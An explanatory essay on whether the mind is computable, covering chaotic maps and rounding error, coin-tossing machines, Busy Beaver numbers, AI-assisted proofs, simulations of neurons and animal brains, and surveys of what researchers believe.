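The doubling that reads out Siegelmann's weight is also a standard example of chaos. It repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole-number part each time, so an error in the starting number doubles at every step.

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, showed how badly ordinary computer arithmetic handles this map. Starting from 1/3, the exact values alternate between 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, but the usual format keeps only 53 significant digits. Each doubling removes a digit from the front, and the computer fills the gap at the end with a zero. After 54 steps the computed value reaches exactly 0 and stays there. Other starting numbers in this format typically reach 0 after about 53 steps. From almost any starting point, the exact map spreads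 its values evenly between 0 and 1, so their long-run average should be 1/2, but the computer gives an average of 0.

Boghosian and colleagues also replaced the doubling with multiplication by other numbers, for which the mistakes are harder to notice. Single precision, a shorter format, has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so every calculation eventually returns to an earlier value and then repeats. They found all the resulting loops. A multiplier of 3/2 gives only ten, the longest with 11,050 steps, while the exact map has loops of every length from three upwards. This distorts long-run averages. When they averaged powers of *x* up to *x*<sup>100</sup>, the error reached 7.5% for a multiplier of 3/2 and 14% for 4/3.

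They concluded that adding digits would not solve the problem, as long as the number of digits is fixed. Coveney told Tufts Now (2019) that chaotic systems are "richer than any digital computer can capture". In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (September 2026), the science writer Roger Highfield, who has written books with Coveney, applies the finding to minds. He points out that brains are full of feedback and chaos, and asks why anyone should assume that a digital machine can reproduce a mind.

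The finding is a good reason to distrust some simulations, but it doesn't apply to Turing machines, which can use as many digits as a calculation requires. Each doubling uses up one digit, so a program that starts with *n* + *k* correct digits still has *k* correct digits after *n* steps. For ten correct digits after a thousand steps, it needs 1,010 at the start. If the starting number is one third, the program can generate those digits itself or avoid the problem by storing the fraction 1/3.

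Computers can also get the averages right. Boghosian and colleagues knew that the ordinary arithmetic was wrong because they had an exact formula to compare it with, an infinite sum that they could calculate to any accuracy by adding enough terms. For the doubling map, a simpler remedy is for the program to add a random digit at the end after each doubling, instead of a zero. The values then spread evenly, and their average is almost exactly one half.

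Some scientists defend ordinary arithmetic with the shadowing lemma. For a large class of chaotic systems, this theorem guarantees that a calculation with small enough rounding errors stays close to some exact solution. Boghosian and colleagues reply that this solution may not be typical. For example, the sequence that falls to 0 is the exact solution for a starting number with finitely many digits. They are right about this, and anyone who simulates a brain with a fixed number of digits should check for such effects.

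A brain doesn't follow an infinitely precise path either. If noise blurs a neuron's voltage after about ten digits, the noise keeps adding new random digits to whatever chaos is present, much like the program with the simple remedy. Two identical brains in identical surroundings would soon behave differently. A simulation with the right kind of noise need not differ from either brain any more than they differ from each other.

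### What a person might do and what they will do

Penrose's doubts about approximating chaotic systems apply to simulations that have to show what a particular system will actually do. He accepts that chaos may be no obstacle if a simulation only has to produce a plausible outcome. A weather program, for example, can produce a realistic storm without being able to predict whether it will rain next Tuesday.

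Engineers building an artificial mind need only plausible outcomes. The machine has to think and talk as a person might, but it doesn't have to say what any actual person would have said at that moment. Predicting what a particular person will order for lunch tomorrow would require an impossibly precise measurement of that person's present state. No instrument could supply the 1,010 digits in the doubling example, although the rule for using them is trivial to compute.

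In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith use chaos to help argue that no artificial intelligence could ever equal human intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that no mathematical model of such a system can run on a computer. Simon (2023) explains in a review of the book that chaos is one of seven features that together make a system fully complex in their sense. The others include a reliable supply of energy that generally keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and a constantly changing boundary between the system and its surroundings.

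According to Campero and colleagues, Landgrebe and Smith also object that engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos, while consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment. A computer's circuits must indeed not behave chaotically, but this reliability allows a program to follow chaotic equations accurately, as the doubling map shows.

Simon agrees that most complex systems cannot be solved exactly, and nor can even three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Scientists therefore use approximations, which become harder to find as a system becomes more chaotic. But for their conclusion to hold, Landgrebe and Smith must show that even an adequate approximation is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that they establish only a practical impossibility with today's mathematics, not a logical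 one. According to PhilPeople, the second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book keeps the same core argument.

The first step of their argument is also weak. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises it as the claim that artificial general intelligence requires software that emulates the kind of system that produces human intelligence. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums without emulating the clerk's brain, so they would need a separate argument to show that general intelligence is different.

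### What a machine can do with a coin

An endless series of fair coin tosses, written with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is almost certainly impossible for any Turing machine to print, like an endless record of radioactive decays. The probability that the first *n* tosses match a given program's output is 2<sup>−n</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the probability that the whole series matches is zero. All possible programs fit into one numbered list, so these zero probabilities can be added up, and the probability that any program matches the series is also zero.

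A machine with a coin can therefore do something that no Turing machine can, but this is not hypercomputation, because the machine has not computed a definite function. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that coin tosses don't help compute one. If a machine with a coin has a nonzero chance of printing one particular infinite sequence, an ordinary Turing machine can print it too.

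Rumyantsev and Shen (2013), in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, give a short proof. Suppose the machine prints the sequence *S* with a probability of 30%. The probability that its output agrees with *S* for the first *n* digits falls towards 30% as *n* grows, so after some digit it is below 40%. An ordinary program can store *S* up to that digit and then find the rest as follows:

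1. Go through all possible series of coin tosses, in longer and longer stretches, and add up the probability that the machine continues with 0 and the probability that it continues with 1.
2. As soon as one of these totals passes 20%, print that digit.
3. Do the same for the next digit.

The total for the right digit must eventually pass 20%, because the machine follows *S* with a probability of 30%. The total for the wrong digit can't also pass 20%, because the two would then add up to more than 40%.

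The result is the same if the machine answers separate questions and is right two times out of three on each. A program can go through the possible sequences of coin tosses until those that lead to the same answer have a combined probability of more than half. So a brain could not use fair coin tosses to solve the halting problem, even with occasional mistakes.

*Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) describes the 1956 theorem as an early predecessor of one that Gerald Sacks proved in 1963. Sacks's theorem is about a machine with an oracle that supplies an endless list of random digits. If the machine can compute a particular sequence from more than a negligible share of all such lists, an ordinary Turing machine can compute that sequence without a list. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) points out that this answers a possible objection to the Church-Turing thesis,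 that a computer might use random choices to compute a function no Turing machine can.

Sacks's theorem also applies to the weights in real neurons. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory, argues that nobody has to write a non-computable number into a network, because any process that a real number affects may lead to non-computable results. It suggests that small differences between biological neurons might have this effect. Almost all real numbers are non-computable, so if a connection's strength had infinitely many digits and was set by chance, its weight would be non-computable. But the weight would help to compute a given non-computable function only if it had the right digits, and by Sacks's theorem, the probability that random digits would help is zero.

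The proofs assume that the coin is fair, or at least that its probability of heads is a computable number. If that probability encoded the halting problem, people could estimate it by tossing the coin many times, but they would have the same trouble with precision as with the rotated spin Nielsen described.

Chance does help with some tasks that have many acceptable answers. One such task is to print an endless list of whole numbers that no computable list matches or exceeds at every place. No ordinary program can do this, because its own list would be computable. A machine that can flip a coin can do it with a probability as close to 1 as its designer likes. So the 1956 theorem does not show that random machines can solve only the problems ordinary machines can, although *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) notes that people sometimes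 read it that way.

Rumyantsev and Shen explain the method with a puzzle about a shop that may sell faulty fireworks. A customer wants either to take home a good firework or to catch the shop selling a bad one, but can test a firework only by letting it off. The customer secretly picks a random number *k* from 0 to 99, tests *k* fireworks and, if they all work, takes the next one home untested. The shop wins only if the first bad firework is the one the customer takes home, and the chance of that is at most 1%.

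For the machine, the fireworks are a rival program's calculations, and a bad one is a calculation that never finishes. To test a calculation, the machine prints zeros while it waits for the result. If the result never comes, the rival has no complete list, so the machine doesn't need to beat it. To take a calculation home, the machine waits for the result before printing anything, and then prints a larger number. It can run against all possible rivals in parallel and take a smaller risk with each new one, which keeps the total probability of failure as low as its designer wants.

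If some events in the brain are truly random, a brain could in principle do such tasks too, as could a laptop connected to a Geiger counter. Neither would be a hypercomputer, because different random events would produce a different list, and no list would be the single correct answer. Random events in neurons would also not prevent a computer from simulating a brain, unless the simulation had to reproduce the exact outcomes that occurred. A program can calculate the probabilities of the outcomes, if these are computable, or use the Geiger counter to choose outcomes with the same probabilities.

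## What has been observed in people and in models of nervous systems?

Watching people cannot prove that they are non-computable, because a program can store any finite record of what they do. If a woman speaks 16,000 words a day for eighty years, a full transcript has about 470 million words and fits on a memory stick. Brain measurements have the same limit. In *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, Leshem reports Deutsch's argument that any finite experiment gives finitely many results with finite precision, so its output is always computable.

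No record can prove that a person is computable either, because a non-computable function can agree with a program on every case anyone has tried. Rapaport (2022) concludes in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thought is non-computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted. But scientists accept most of what they know without that kind of proof, and some observations would be much harder to explain than others.

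### What would count as strong evidence

Suppose a man says he can tell whether any program will stop. Experimenters could lock him in a room without a computer, choose the programs after closing the door so that nobody could prepare the answers beforehand, and give him a minute for each one. They would need programs whose behaviour they already knew but that nobody else could work out in time. They could write these by choosing a secret key and using the codebreaking trick, in which a program stops if a certain digit of the key is 1. The chance of guessing a hundred independent answers correctly is 2<sup>−100</sup>, about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>.

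He might still have a hidden computer or an unknown method for breaking the cipher, so the experimenters could use longer keys and add unrelated problems about tilings, equations and prime numbers. They could check his answers to these problems as mathematicians solved them. If he kept answering correctly within a minute, an ordinary explanation would need a separate undiscovered method for each kind of problem. A single ability to answer halting questions would then be the simpler explanation, though still unproven. Nobody is known to have passed a test like this.

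Leshem asked whether unlimited testing could do better. A box prints an endless list of 0s and 1s, and a theory predicts that they record, in order, which programs stop. After each digit, a tester announces "accept" or "reject". The tester may change their mind, but must eventually settle on "accept" if the whole list is right and on "reject" if it is wrong. Leshem proved that no computable rule for these decisions works for every possible list.

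To see why, suppose such a rule exists and that, on the right list, it always accepts from the thousandth digit onwards. It can't do the same on any wrong list, because it must eventually settle on "reject". A program could use this to find, say, the fiftieth digit of the right list:

1. Write out every possible list of some length greater than 1,000.
2. Discard each list that the rule rejects at any point from the thousandth digit onwards.
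3. If the remaining lists all have the same fiftieth digit, print it. Otherwise, start again with longer lists.

The remaining lists must agree at some length. If they never did, we could use them to build an endless wrong list that the rule accepts from the thousandth digit onwards. The program could find all the other digits in the same way, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

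Leshem goes too far in concluding that anyone who accepts non-computable processes must revise Karl Popper's idea that experiments can refute a scientific theory. The result depends on the box giving only 0s and 1s. If the box also had to give the number of steps that each stopping program takes, the tester could check that number by running the program for that many steps. A false "never stops" would be exposed when the program stopped. The test would therefore eventually catch any wrong box that finished each answer, and would never reject a correct one. The remaining practical obstacle is that even very short programs can run for an extremely long time before they stop.

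### The Busy Beaver problem

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this fact into a competition called the Busy Beaver game. The competitors are Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols, which here are a blank and a stroke, and each starts on a blank tape. Machines that run for ever are disqualified. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, write S(*n*) for the largest number of steps that any of the others takes. This machine is a winner for two states:

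| State | If the square is blank | If the square has a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a stroke, move right, go to state B | Keep the stroke, move left, go to state B |
| B | Write a stroke, move left, go to state A | Keep the stroke, move right, stop |

It stops after six steps and leaves four strokes on the tape, so S(2) is 6.

No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, anyone could run a machine with *n* states for S(*n*) steps and find out whether it ever stops, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Any number larger than S(*n*) would also work, so S(*n*) must eventually overtake every function that a program can compute.

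Each value is a whole number, and people have found five of them. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum.

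The bbchallenge collaboration, a group of volunteers, proved it in 2024. A five-state machine has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each rule has 21 possibilities, so there are 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 16.7 trillion, machines. The collaboration reduced the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones.

A computer could show that a machine stops by running it until it did. For the others, the volunteers wrote programs called deciders, each able to prove that many similar machines run for ever. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For example, a machine in state A on a blank square might always write a stroke, move right and stay in state A. If everything to its right is blank, it is in the same situation after every step, so it never stops.

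Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. A contributor known as mxdys put the whole proof into Coq, a program that checks proofs, which ensured that nobody had overlooked a machine.

The six-state value is unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which the collaboration maintains, 608 machines remained unsolved on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. The longest-running six-state machine known to stop, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>. The number of steps is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is itself a tower of just over eight tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That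 Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

One unsolved machine, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and a counter at zero. It repeatedly multiplies the number by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Each even number adds two to the counter, each odd number subtracts one, and the machine stops if the counter falls below zero. If even and odd numbers are about equally common, the counter rises by half per step on average, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever. But nobody can prove that a long enough run of odd numbers never occurs. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule, and nobody can determine S(6) without answering it.

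### People get stuck where programs do

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and several colleagues used the Busy Beaver problem to argue that people hypercompute. Their paper, *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2006), starts from Gödel's remark that the human mind has a power "converging to infinity". They call the argument "formidable, not conclusive". It goes roughly as follows:

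1. People have found the first few Busy Beaver values.
2. Whenever people have found one value, they can eventually find the next.
3. So people can find every value.
4. No Turing machine can do that, so people hypercompute.

The whole argument depends on the second step, and five successes do little to support it. An ordinary program that searches through every possible proof in standard set theory would eventually find the same five values but fail at some later one. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in set theory and stops if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, this machine never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem, set theory can't prove that. The program would therefore never find a proof of the value of S(748). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspects that it would already fail at S(20).

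Bringsjord could reply, like Gödel, that people would get past that point by finding new axioms. They may, but none of the five values required an axiom beyond those of set theory, so the record doesn't show whether people can always do this.

Antihydra would be a good place to look for a non-computable ability. Since June 2024, people have studied it by running it, estimating the odds that it stops and looking for a proof, all of which a computer can do. Their failure so far doesn't prove that they lack such an ability, because earlier confident predictions of failure on this problem turned out to be wrong. Solving it wouldn't be evidence of hypercomputation either, since one program could check their proof and another could have searched for it.

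AI models now do some of the work of inventing new methods of proof, which a defender might say is the non-computable part. In September 2026 the number of unsolved six-state machines fell from 999 to 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. The game also has a version for Fractran, a programming language in which each program is a list of fractions. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the model Claude Opus 4.6 proved in March 2026 that all 140 programs still unsolved at size 21 run for ever. The researchers then found a program at size 22 whose behaviour depends on a hard problem like Antihydra's, and BusyBeaverWiki now classes that size as hard too. So far, people and AI models have run into the same kind of obstacle.

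### What AI mathematics shows

Halting questions also include much more famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 744 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so we know that this machine never stops.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as number theorists had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

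Claude runs on ordinary digital chips, so its part of the work was computable. Penrose's case depends partly on the idea that mathematicians find proofs through an understanding that no computation could provide. If research at this level required that understanding, computers should have got stuck well before the Riemann hypothesis.

Defenders of the idea could credit the insight to Alpöge, who chose the approach and brought Claude to a promising setting for the problem, but Claude then worked out many of the decisive steps, including some that surprised Alpöge. They could also say that Claude borrowed its insight from the human mathematics in its training data. That may explain where its ability came from, but the ability now consists of arithmetic on a finite list of numbers, so a computer can use whatever Claude learned from mathematicians to prove new theorems.

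The proof does not refute Penrose's main claim that no single program captures everything mathematicians could ever come to know. The Riemann hypothesis is one theorem, and a million more AI proofs would still be a finite number. Support for Penrose would require an area of mathematics in which people keep making progress and AI models don't, however much computing power they have. Even if that lasted a long time, a better program could end it.

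The checking of the proof is also a real example of Penrose's argument. Mathematicians trust Lean's logic, although it can't prove its own consistency, and they have reasons for doing so. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they never accept a false proof. A computer program that works with a strong enough set theory can follow the same reasoning.

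### A nerve impulse on a hand-cranked calculator

Penrose's claim is also about the brain, so models of nervous systems provide a different kind of evidence. The most successful model of a nerve impulse comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction and excitation in nerve* (1952), they studied a nerve fibre of the squid that is thick enough to hold a wire. They fixed the voltage across its membrane at various levels and measured how much current flowed. They then summarised the measurements in an equation for the voltage *V*:

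*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*⁴(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>)

*C* is the charge the membrane stores per volt, and *I* is the current the experimenter supplies. The next two terms are the currents of sodium and potassium ions, and the last is a small leak current. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for its current, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current would stop. *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane's channels are open. Each follows a rule such as d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*, where *α* and *β* depend on the voltage.

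When the voltage rises a little, *m* increases quickly, so sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, producing the sharp upstroke of the impulse. A slower fall in *h* then shuts off the sodium, while a slower rise in *n* lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

Huxley solved the equations on a hand-cranked calculator because Cambridge's computer was out of action. To find how fast an impulse travels along the fibre, he guessed a speed and calculated the voltage that followed from it. If the guess was wrong, the voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, so he adjusted the speed until the voltage returned to its resting value. The result was 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2. Hodgkin and Huxley had not used any measurement of a travelling impulse to build the equations.

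A program can solve these equations in small steps, as it can for a cooling cup of tea. But the equations describe only one stretch of fibre and leave out synapses and learning. They also use the average behaviour of the channels, although each channel opens and closes at random, and this randomness matters in thin fibres with few channels. Later researchers added many other kinds of channel to model other neurons.

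Even a perfect model could not predict every impulse exactly, because a model can't reliably predict an impulse more precisely than the neuron itself repeats it. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly gave the same current to neurons from a rat's cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the impulses drifted apart from one trial to the next. When it fluctuated as natural signals do, the neurons repeated their impulses to within about a millisecond.

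### A fly, a worm and a mouse

In 2024 researchers published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain and their connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of the map to model more than 125,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the accumulated total, and fires when that total reaches a threshold. The map gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and its images suggested whether each connection excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

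They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired, including the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. In real flies, they used light to switch on individual neurons and watched whether the mouthparts moved. They did similar work on the circuit flies use to clean their antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check were correct. Most of these predictions were about whether a neuron or a movement would respond at all, which is much easier to predict than exact activity. The model treats all neurons as alike and as silent without input. It also leaves out hunger and other internal states, direct electrical connections, and chemical signals that spread beyond the synapses.

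Those omissions can matter a great deal, even in an animal as small as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the map. Part of the reason was ordinary biology, since some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, which the map doesn't show. In mutant worms that could not release these chemicals normally, some of the unexpected responses disappeared.

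In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang and colleagues described an artificial neural network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to images unlike those in the films, such as moving dots, and helped to identify the neurons' anatomical types. It models the relation between what a mouse sees and how its neurons respond, but doesn't represent the voltages and ion channels that produce the response.

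The accuracy of such models depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In a 2023 competition to predict how the mouse visual cortex responds to new films, the winning model's predictions correlated at about 0.3 with the response to a single showing, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the organisers averaged the responses to several showings of the same film, the correlation rose to just over 0.5. Averaging reduces activity that differs between showings, so much of the single-showing error came from variation that the film doesn't determine, including noise and the effects of the mouse's behaviour and attention.

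The other approach builds a model of the cortex from its parts. In November 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo simulated about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, close to the size of a whole mouse cortex, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The equations for each neuron derive from Hodgkin and Huxley's. Fugaku took about half a minute to simulate each second of activity. The simulation showed that a computer can run a model of this size, but it didn't predict what any particular mouse's brain would do. It left out changes in synapses through learning, the chemicals that alter how whole regions behave, and realistic signals from the senses.

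All these models are computable because researchers built them from computable rules, so running them could never reveal a non-computable process directly. Their success is still some evidence against a large non-computable effect. If a non-computable process largely determined how a fly responds to sugar, a model without it should have done badly, especially with only one adjustable number. But the models are too inaccurate to exclude a smaller effect. For example, a model with an 11% error in the speed of a squid's nerve impulse can't rule out a process that changes that speed by 1%. Penrose also expects non-computable events to matter for conscious understanding, which these models do not test.

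The models' failures are even weaker evidence for a non-computable mind, because they could come from missing data. For example, nobody has measured the strength of every synapse in a mouse or the exact state of its brain when a recording begins. A more informative experiment would use a small circuit in which researchers had measured every connection, chemical signal and source of noise. If the same mismatch between the circuit and the model persisted as the measurements improved, the model would be missing something.

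The missing part could still be computable. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury did not move quite as Newton's laws predicted. An unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on Uranus, and explaining Mercury's motion required Einstein's new theory of gravity. A computer can calculate both orbits with these additions.

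## How unlikely do researchers think a non-computable mind is, and on what grounds?

Most researchers who have written on the subject think a computer could in principle simulate a brain, though no survey has come to light that asks scientists or philosophers whether the mind is computable. The clearest recent statement of the prevailing opinion is a footnote in the September 2026 report by Chandaria and colleagues, whose fourteen authors include the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. According to the footnote, the mainstream view is that the brain is a classical system, meaning that its workings don't depend on quantum superpositions, and that standard numerical methods could in principle simulate it. In the same footnote, Chandaria and colleagues call the computability of the brain "an active empirical and theoretical question" and mention the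 arguments of Penrose and Siegelmann as ways the brain could turn out not to be computable.

The footnote cites no poll, so "mainstream" is the judgement of well-informed people about their own fields. The footnote's evidence for the mainstream view is Tegmark's calculation that superpositions in the brain disappear far too quickly to matter. The view doesn't depend on that calculation, because a Turing machine could simulate a quantum brain too.

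Few people have ranked the possibilities. Elwes's blog post on the Church-Turing thesis lists them from most to least likely as a computable mind, a mind that depends on true randomness, a mind with an extra metaphysical ingredient, and a hypercomputing mind.

### What the nearest surveys asked

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) report a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. Some questions were about whole brain emulation, defined as a digital copy of a brain's internal causal structure close enough that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Participants imagined that researchers had a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, and estimated the probability that this would in theory allow an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other animals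 of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells. The median predicted date for the first human emulation was around 2125.

A neuroscientist who answered 40% may have had no doubts about computability but thought that a preserved brain loses too much information. The higher figure fits this reading, since extra recordings would not make a non-computable process computable. Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance that anyone will ever emulate a human brain below 10%. That group should include everyone convinced that no computer can reproduce the brain's behaviour, as well as people who only think the task is too hard, so convinced believers in a non-computable brain were probably a small minority of the sample. The sample may be unrepresentative, because only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists invited responded,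 and about a quarter of those did not finish.

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022), in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations*, surveyed 166 consciousness researchers who had attended their field's annual conference in 2018 or 2019. When asked whether machines could have consciousness, 67.1% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes". These answers don't show how many think the mind is computable, because Penrose could also answer yes, since he allows for a conscious device that uses the missing physics. Searle also thought that machines could think, because brains are machines.

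Respondents to the same survey also rated ten theories of consciousness. Quantum theories got the worst average rating, with 14.3% of respondents calling them promising and 53.9% not promising. This is the closest thing to a poll on Orch OR, but "promising" was not defined, and a quantum theory of consciousness need not involve anything non-computable. 67.5% of respondents thought that a full explanation of the brain's functions and behaviour would leave something about consciousness unexplained. At least a third must therefore both believe this and think that machines could be conscious, so doubts about explaining consciousness are a poor guide to opinions about machine consciousness.

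Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Most were researchers on digital minds, AI, philosophy and cognitive science, and a few were professional forecasters. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. If "computer" means an ordinary computer, someone who answers 90% can give at most a 10% chance to the idea that all experience requires a non-computable process. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. The reasons for doubt they list include the possible need for a biological body and the chance that some future theory will rule digital minds out, but not non-computable physics.

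### Which claim do the dissenters reject?

Chandaria and colleagues point out that the case for minds in computers depends on three separate claims:

- The brain's relevant dynamics are computable.
- Hardware that people could actually build can run the simulation.
- The simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Only people who reject the claim about computability believe in a non-computable brain. They include Penrose and Savelyev, though Savelyev concedes that non-computable physical processes are "not entirely expected".

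*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is harder to classify. It argues that nobody can mathematically model the mind we know from introspection, and that a process nobody can model is not computable. But it also notes that, by Deutsch's version of the physical thesis, a universal quantum computer could simulate the physical evolution of a brain. The difficulty it raises is specifying the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly interacts with. If a quantum computer could run this simulation, so could a Turing machine, given enough time, and the brain would be computable even if nobody could ever collect the data.

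### Organisms that make their own parts

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, argued that the organisation of living things makes them non-computable. In *Life Itself* (1991) he contrasted organisms with machines, whose parts come from a factory. An organism's enzymes turn food into tissue, but they wear out, so the organism has to replace them. It also has to replace whatever makes the enzymes, and so on. This series is endless unless everything that makes a part of the organism is itself a product of the organism, which Rosen called "closure to efficient causation". He concluded that no Turing machine can fully simulate such a system, because each part can be specified only in terms of the others.

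However, a loop of causes need not be a loop of definitions. Suppose a cell contains two enzymes, A and B, and each makes the other from food. Every minute, a tenth of each enzyme breaks down, and every ten molecules of one enzyme make one molecule of the other. If the cell starts with 1,000 molecules of A and 500 of B, it has 950 of A and 550 of B after one minute, then 910 and 590 after two, and both numbers eventually settle at 750. A program can simulate this because the amount of A now depends on the amount of B a minute ago, not on the amount of B now.

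Researchers have answered Rosen with more serious models. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in Church's lambda calculus, which can describe exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. A year later Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues simulated a system of three interlocking chemical cycles that makes all its own catalysts and keeps running even though they constantly break down. The computer running the simulation does not make its own parts, as a defender of Rosen could point out. That may matter to whether the simulation is alive, but it doesn't show that the simulation gets the chemistry wrong. Mossio and colleagues left open the possibility that a richer definition of life would be harder to compute.

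The biologist Johannes Jaeger and several colleagues made a related argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They argue that an algorithm can solve only a problem that somebody has already defined, while an organism has to find out for itself what matters in its surroundings. For example, someone locked out of the house may notice that a bank card can push back the latch, although nobody has ever listed "opens doors" among a bank card's uses. A program would need a rule for choosing what is relevant, and somebody would have to decide beforehand what that rule should take into account. They conclude that no formal system can completely capture this ability, and that thought is therefore not fundamentally computational.

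This is a problem for programmers who want to write rules for common sense, but a simulation of the person's molecules would not need a list of uses for bank cards. The simulated person would either notice the card or not, just as storms appear in a weather program that has no rule about storms. To show that such a simulation must fail, Jaeger would have to identify something in the body that moves in a way no program can calculate, and the argument about relevance doesn't do that.

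Jaeger's argument has much in common with enactivism, a family of views in which the mind depends on a living body acting in its surroundings. Campero and colleagues distinguish several enactivist objections to digital consciousness. One is that consciousness involves a non-computable interaction between an organism and its environment. Others are that consciousness needs analogue processing or a living system, and either is compatible with a computer being able to predict everything the organism does.

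### Doubts about consciousness in computers

Seth's doubts are also about consciousness, not computability. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate and blood sugar, to keep it alive. In his view, feelings are how these predictions seem from the inside, and they help control the body. A program could calculate the same predictions without having a body to keep alive. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that neuroscience gives reasons to think intelligence is not enough for subjective experience. Their claim does not require the brain to do anything a computer cannot calculate.

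Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system influence one another as a whole. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four simple units that scores 391 on this measure, and a 117-unit computer that exactly reproduces the network's output but scores less than 6. The network is computable, since the computer simulates it without error, but according to the theory the computer lacks nearly all of whatever consciousness the network has.

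Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's "biological computationalism", as Chandaria and colleagues report it, holds that brains differ from digital computers in two ways. Processes at every scale, from ion channels to rhythms across the whole brain, affect one another so strongly that nobody can separate them into layers like software and hardware. Brains also compute with continuous quantities such as ion flows and electric fields. Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness may need this kind of computation, but they don't restrict it to living tissue.

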